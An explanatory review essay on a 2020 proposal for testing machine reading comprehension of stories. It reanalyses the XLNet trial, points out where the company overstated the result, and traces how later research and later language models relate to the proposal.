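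By the same calculation, XLNet did better on causal and motivational questions (30% of the gap) than on spatial and temporal ones (18%). Dunietz and colleagues had also thought that questions with general rules as answers, such as "People sometimes trick others for their own gain", might be especially difficult, but XLNet did about as well on these as on causal and motivational questions whose answers mentioned the characters.

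Dunietz and colleagues call XLNet's performance brittle because its score fell by 17 points when it had to answer every wording of a question correctly, while the human score fell by only 3. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the human score fell less mainly because humans made so few mistakes. If XLNet's answers to two wordings were unrelated, it would get both right 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37). If it always got both right or both wrong, the figure would be 37%. Its actual score of 20% is closer to the figure for unrelated answers. For humans, unrelated answers would give 92% (0.96 × 0.96), and their actual score of 93% is also close to that.

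XLNet's correct answers are still open to doubt, because after getting one wording right, it got the other right only about 54% of the time (20 divided by 37). Even the small sign of consistency is uncertain, since the difference between 14% and 20% is about six variant groups, and some groups were easier to guess than others.

Some inconsistency may also come from the questions. In one variant group, the first question is what happened when the two men drove together (they came to a small house), and the second is how the man's directions turned out (they led to where he wanted to go). A reader could know the first answer without having worked out the second.

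### How much the trial can support

The trial is strong evidence that XLNet did badly on this test. Dunietz and colleagues also call it strong evidence that existing systems could not do what the template requires, but that depends on their argument that the leading models of the time were all similar and that no existing dataset would have prepared a model much better than RACE. The argument was plausible in early 2020, since XLNet was within five points of the best single model on RACE, but they didn't test it. The trial also used only two stories. Its 201 questions return to the same handful of events, so they provide much less evidence than 201 questions about different stories would.

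The bigger difficulty is that the new test differed from RACE in two ways, either of which could have lowered XLNet's score. It asked about different content, and its distractors were designed to catch a system that relies on matching words. Testing XLNet on RACE's own questions with equally misleading distractors, or on the new questions with ordinary ones, would have helped separate the two effects. Dunietz and colleagues report neither control, nor do they give XLNet's score on RACE's original questions about the same two stories.

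The distractors are also awkward for a paper that opposes designing tests for difficulty. A reasonable defence is that the record determined the questions, and the distractors only made them harder to answer without understanding the story. The procedure, as described, also doesn't discard questions that XLNet could answer. But with easier distractors XLNet would presumably have scored higher without understanding any more, so its 37% score doesn't measure how much of the stories it understood.

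One person wrote nearly all the questions, so the trial could not show that the template makes a test systematic, which is the main argument for using it. Showing that would require several people to produce similar tests from the same story. The trial also did not use the weighted rubric, so it provides no evidence on whether the pyramid method works for stories.

XLNet had learned to choose from four options, so Dunietz and colleagues split longer lists into shorter ones that each included the correct answer, and XLNet had to choose it every time. Splitting the lists probably didn't affect XLNet's score. Models like XLNet usually score each option separately and pick the highest, so an option that beats all the others in one long list will also beat them in several short ones. But splitting did make guessing less likely to succeed, reducing the odds from 1 in 7 to 1 in 16 for a question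 with seven options. With unsplit lists, chance would be about 20% rather than 15%, and XLNet would have closed about 22% of the gap instead of 27%.

It is also unclear which version of XLNet Dunietz and colleagues tested. The 81.75% is exactly the score published in *XLNet* (2019), so they may have quoted it instead of measuring their own copy. Zhang and colleagues got a similar score, 80.1%, when they fine-tuned the large version themselves. But Dunietz and colleagues describe their model as trained on books and Wikipedia, which matches the smaller version. The large version, which earned the 81.75%, was also trained on news and web pages. Dunietz's team may have shortened the description, but if they did use the smaller model, its RACE score was probably lower and the contrast with the new test smaller.

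### The company's version of the numbers

Elemental Cognition overstated the gap between XLNet's scores on RACE and on the company's own questions. Its announcement of the paper gives the result as "just 20% of the questions", but XLNet answered 37% of the questions correctly, and 20% is its score for variant groups. In *Why is AI so confused by language?*, Ferrucci contrasts "over 80%" on reading comprehension questions with "more like 20%" on the team's own, and a post on the company's website repeats the comparison. The RACE score counts each question separately, so the comparable figures are about 82% and 37%.

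Ferrucci says the team's "over 200" questions were about Enzo and Mia's race, whereas the paper's 201 questions are about two RACE stories. He may have meant another trial, but because the numbers are similar, he was probably describing the same one loosely.

XLNet closed about 82% of the gap between guessing and the 94.5% ceiling on RACE, but only 27% of the gap between guessing and human performance on the new questions.

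## How researchers responded and how the claims stand today

Soon after the conference, Dunietz and Ferrucci argued to a wider audience that researchers should design reading tests differently and that the language models of the time were heading in the wrong direction. Models have improved greatly since then, which counts against the claim about models but does little to settle the one about tests.

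### The authors' public case

In his MIT Technology Review article of 31 July 2020, Dunietz wrote that the field was growing tired of "leaderboard-chasing" and doubted that another point or two on a benchmark made any real tool better. He argued that a research assistant or a game character needs a faithful model of the world a text describes, so a test should check systematically whether the system has one. He added that this applies "however systems are implemented", so his argument doesn't depend on any particular technology failing.

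But he also wrote that the models of 2020 were nowhere close to this level of comprehension. Ferrucci went further in a post on Elemental Cognition's website, calling language models "super-parrots" because they do everything by estimating what a human would probably write. He argued that people leave out what their readers already know, so much of what a reader needs is missing from the text a model learns from. A model can learn from text that "bowl" often appears near "kitchen", but writers rarely mention that bowls have raised edges or that hungry people go to kitchens to find food.

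In Ferrucci's example, Manny approaches the table with a steaming roast. Emma tells him to watch out and says she has moved the water for him. To explain this, a system has to realise that Manny might have knocked over a glass and that Emma acted to prevent it. Ferrucci allowed that a powerful computer might work such things out from enough text ("Impossible? Perhaps not"), but he found it implausible because shallow patterns are so much easier to learn. He feared that this approach would "never achieve deeper understanding". He also said that Elemental Cognition had specific ideas about what to do instead, so the company stood to gain if he was right.

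### What other researchers made of the paper

The earliest independent response was favorable. Joe put the paper first in his list of conference highlights, praised its clarity and called the idea simple, "seemingly obvious, even". Another attendee compared it with CheckList, the conference's best paper, which proposed testing language systems one capability at a time. The attendee saved the authors' replies to Vajjala and Tsarfaty, but not a discussion of more than 50 replies that Emily Bender had joined. Bender, a linguist, had co-written another paper at the conference arguing that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone.

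Praise on a forum is weak evidence of influence. Four research papers from 2021 and 2022 cite the proposal, but none of them uses the template to write a test.

Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, came closest to adopting the template. Gardner is the researcher who had wanted tests to ask arbitrary questions. Their survey sorts reading skills into five dimensions and puts the template's four kinds of content under one of them, "world modeling". They add belief states, because readers also keep track of who knows what, and the template covers beliefs only where they lead to actions. This is useful because the old man's trick on Mr. Green works only if Mr. Green doesn't know where they are going. Rogers and colleagues also list datasets about the properties of characters, which have no obvious place in the template.

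In *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments* (2022), Sang, Mou and colleagues describe the template as part of a recent move towards a more comprehensive view of stories. By their account, language researchers already asked about place, time and cause, and the template added motivation. They sort tests differently, by subject (events, characters, setting or the function of each part of the plot) and by whether a reader needs a short stretch of text or the whole story.

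Sang and colleagues wanted to organise existing tests, whereas Dunietz and colleagues wanted to specify what a new test should cover. Sang and colleagues don't argue against the template. Their chart of example tests has no entry for understanding the setting across a whole story, and the template's spatial questions would help to fill that gap.

Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, also started from psychological research on situation models. They mention the template in one sentence, among several earlier schemes, and build their own with three levels: working out what each sentence means, connecting sentences, and forming a coherent picture of the whole situation. In one of their examples, a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother is sleeping. The questions at the three levels are who climbed out, where she went after escaping,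 and what would have happened if her mother had been awake.

This scheme puts relations of place, time and cause at the middle level and characters' goals at the top. If that is right, a system could answer many of the template's questions by connecting a few sentences, without a picture of the whole story. Sugawara and colleagues also worry more about whether a correct answer shows understanding. They suggest removing the information a question is supposed to depend on and checking whether people can still answer it. If they can, the question doesn't test understanding of that information. Dunietz and colleagues report no such check on their own questions. The two teams agree on many other points, including the value of a scoring rubric and of fictional stories.

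*Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson, Tsarfaty and colleagues, 2022) builds on bAbI, the existing dataset that Dunietz and colleagues had liked best. It cites the 2020 paper in passing, for the importance of story understanding and the relevance of bAbI, and describes a program that generates new bAbI stories. These stories combine skills that the original tasks mostly tested separately, such as following pronouns and keeping track of objects. Among models that had scored above 99% on the original tasks, accuracy on the new combinations fell by 20–50% for those with general training on text and by 50–80% for those without it.

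T5, a Google language model, also answered some questions correctly while systematically failing equivalent rewordings. This resembles XLNet's trouble with variant groups but is better evidence because a program generated thousands of test questions. However, Tamari and colleagues left bAbI's tasks on time and motivation for later, although these were among the closest to the template. They also judged their new tests partly by whether the tests ranked models in the same order as SQuAD, a standard that Dunietz and colleagues would be unlikely to have chosen.

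### GLUCOSE and the four next steps

Dunietz and colleagues ended their paper by asking the field to refine the template's questions, better define the answers and scoring, build datasets from the template, and develop better systems. They said they were working on all four. Of the papers above, the one by Rogers and colleagues, who were outside Elemental Cognition, made the clearest refinement to the questions by adding belief states.

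Elemental Cognition's own contribution included *GLUCOSE*, the dataset of explanations for children's stories, which appeared later in 2020. Chu-Carroll worked on both projects, and the GLUCOSE team thanked Dunietz and Ferrucci for their advice. Workers read a five-sentence story with one sentence selected, and gave up to ten kinds of explanation:

| | What led to the sentence | What followed from it |
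|---|---|---|
| Events | An event that caused or enabled it | An event that it caused or enabled |
| Feelings | An emotion or basic drive that motivated it | An emotion that it caused |
| Location | Where someone or something was | A change of location |
| Possession | What someone had | A change of possession |
| Other attributes | Any other state that enabled it | Any other change |

In one story, a car turns in front of Gage while he is riding his bike, so he turns sharply and falls off. To explain why Gage turned, workers wrote that the car had turned in front of him, that he wanted safety and that he was close to the car. The general rule for the explanation about safety was that wanting safety makes people move away from dangerous things.

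For GLUCOSE, 371 workers wrote about 670,000 statements and rules for 4,881 stories, far more than in the template's pilot. To work at this scale, the team simplified the task. They cut the kinds of explanation from 18 to the ten that workers could reliably tell apart, and merged "cause" with "enable" because workers disagreed about the difference. Workers also didn't have to say what would have happened instead, which was central to the template's why-questions.

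GLUCOSE made the most progress on scoring. Workers filled in separate slots for the subject, verb and object, which made different people's answers easier to compare. The team also limited the test set to cases where three highly rated workers had given similar answers. On this test set, the word-overlap measure BLEU correlated with human ratings at 0.89, although Dunietz and colleagues had doubted that such measures would work for open-ended answers. But limiting the test set this way excludes events that sensible people explain differently, and Dunietz and colleagues had wanted to keep those and weight the answers.

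Human judges then rated models' explanations from 0 to 3. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, averaged between 0.6 and 1.2 on the ten kinds of explanation. After training on GLUCOSE, a version of GPT-2 that had to supply only the missing half of each specific statement scored between 1.8 and 2.5. T5 did better with the same kind of training and was competitive with people on many kinds of explanation, although people still scored higher overall.

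These results from Ferrucci's own company weaken his argument somewhat, because they show that a system built to predict text could learn a lot of common sense once people had written it down. But Ferrucci doubted whether ordinary text contained enough of it.

GLUCOSE did not provide the test that Dunietz and colleagues had proposed. Its creators scored each explanation separately and left consistency across a story for later work. A model could therefore put Gage near the car in one answer and far from it in another without losing marks for the contradiction.

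### How later models did on stories

Language models can now do kinds of reading that the 2020 paper didn't consider. In *Beyond Facts* (2026), Guo, Tsai and colleagues gave six models 50 viewers' comments on a recent film or piece of music. The models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to estimate what share of the comments were positive, or name the most common topics. All six did far better than guessing. They had the most trouble with combinations, such as the share of comments that both discussed the lyrics and were positive.

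The films and music came out after the models' training data ended, but the models could often estimate the audience's reaction from just basic facts about the work. A good answer therefore doesn't always show that a model has understood the comments. The study also has no questions about time, place, cause or motive in a story.

More direct evidence comes from an older model, GPT-4. In *Text Understanding in GPT-4 vs Humans*, Shultz, Wise and Nobandegani (2024) tested it on 11 short, mildly funny stories from a test for people with brain damage. Clinicians keep the test out of public view, so GPT-4 had probably not seen most of the stories. It scored 97% on 88 yes-or-no questions, compared with 93% for 40 adults without brain damage. On questions about things the stories only implied, GPT-4 scored 93% and the adults 90.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

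GPT-4 never gave a wrong answer, but six times it said that the story didn't provide the information. Shultz and colleagues gave it half marks for these answers. Without those half marks, its score would have been 93%, the same as the human score. When they asked for a summary that included unstated ideas, GPT-4 offered 54 inferences beyond those in the test. These inferences are much harder to explain by lucky guessing than a score on yes-or-no questions is.

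There were signs of this ability even in GPT-3, the newest model when Ferrucci wrote his post. Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021), in *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?*, tested it on a newspaper story that the AI pioneer John McCarthy had proposed as a challenge in 1976. Robbers push a furniture salesman, Mr. Hug, down an elevator shaft and try to crush him with the elevator car. The best version of GPT-3 answered up to 21 of McCarthy's 25 questions correctly, although the researchers considered about five of its answers debatable. They also wrote questions of their own. Some of the examples they report fit the template's four kinds:

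| Kind | GPT-3 could say | GPT-3 got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Who had the money at the end | Who was not in the store during the robbery |
| Temporal | What happened between the robbers' arrival and the push | Whether the elevator car reached the springs before Mr. Hug finished falling |
| Causal | What would have happened if Mr. Hug had been Superman | What would have happened if he had been on the second floor |
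| Motivational | Why he gave the robbers $1,200 | None among their examples |

GPT-3 did well on questions about motives and poorly on those that required several steps of reasoning, especially about time. Summers-Stay and colleagues also examined the claim that systems cannot learn from text what writers leave unsaid, which was essentially Ferrucci's worry. They found that GPT-3 could supply the missing information in many cases, such as how a freight elevator relates to freight. But it could also fail to do so when they changed the wording, and it answered that a "downtown Brooklyn store" sells "Brooklyn".

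Ferrucci's fear has therefore not come true, at least for what these systems could do with short stories. In his defence, the later models did not learn only by predicting ordinary text. The best version of GPT-3 had extra training on examples of question answering, and developers have since added much more training of other kinds. Ferrucci's evidence that models lacked the kind of world model he meant was that they failed questions about when, where and why things happened. Later successes on such questions should therefore count in the models' favour, although a system could arguably answer correctly without such a world model.

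These studies don't show how far models have improved on each part of the template. Shultz and colleagues sorted their questions by whether they concerned main ideas or details, and stated or implied information. None of the three studies used the 201 questions from the XLNet trial, so their scores can't be compared directly with XLNet's 37%. New stories with new questions would be a better test than giving those 201 questions to a current model, which may have seen both the questions and the RACE stories in training. The questions have been public since 2020, and the stories for longer.

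### A test that starts from real work

The research group Epoch AI has recently gone further than the template in designing tests around what applications need. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) built a test from work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged models by the standards they expect of human work. Their complaints about ordinary benchmarks resemble those made in 2020. They say designers often aim to measure progress over past models and often limit themselves to tasks that are easy to grade. In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

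A month later, the follow-up *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. A model can therefore lead such an index and still fall short on real work. Dunietz and colleagues had no such evidence from real tasks when they argued that difficulty is a weak guide to usefulness. Hong's evidence comes from one organisation's work, though, and the results might be different elsewhere.

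Epoch's approach needs no theory of what a reader should understand, because the designers start with a task and can see whether the result is good enough. But a poor result doesn't show what went wrong. A model that writes a bad research plan may have misunderstood its sources, or understood them and planned badly. A list of what the sources contain, like the one Dunietz and colleagues proposed for stories, would help tell which happened.
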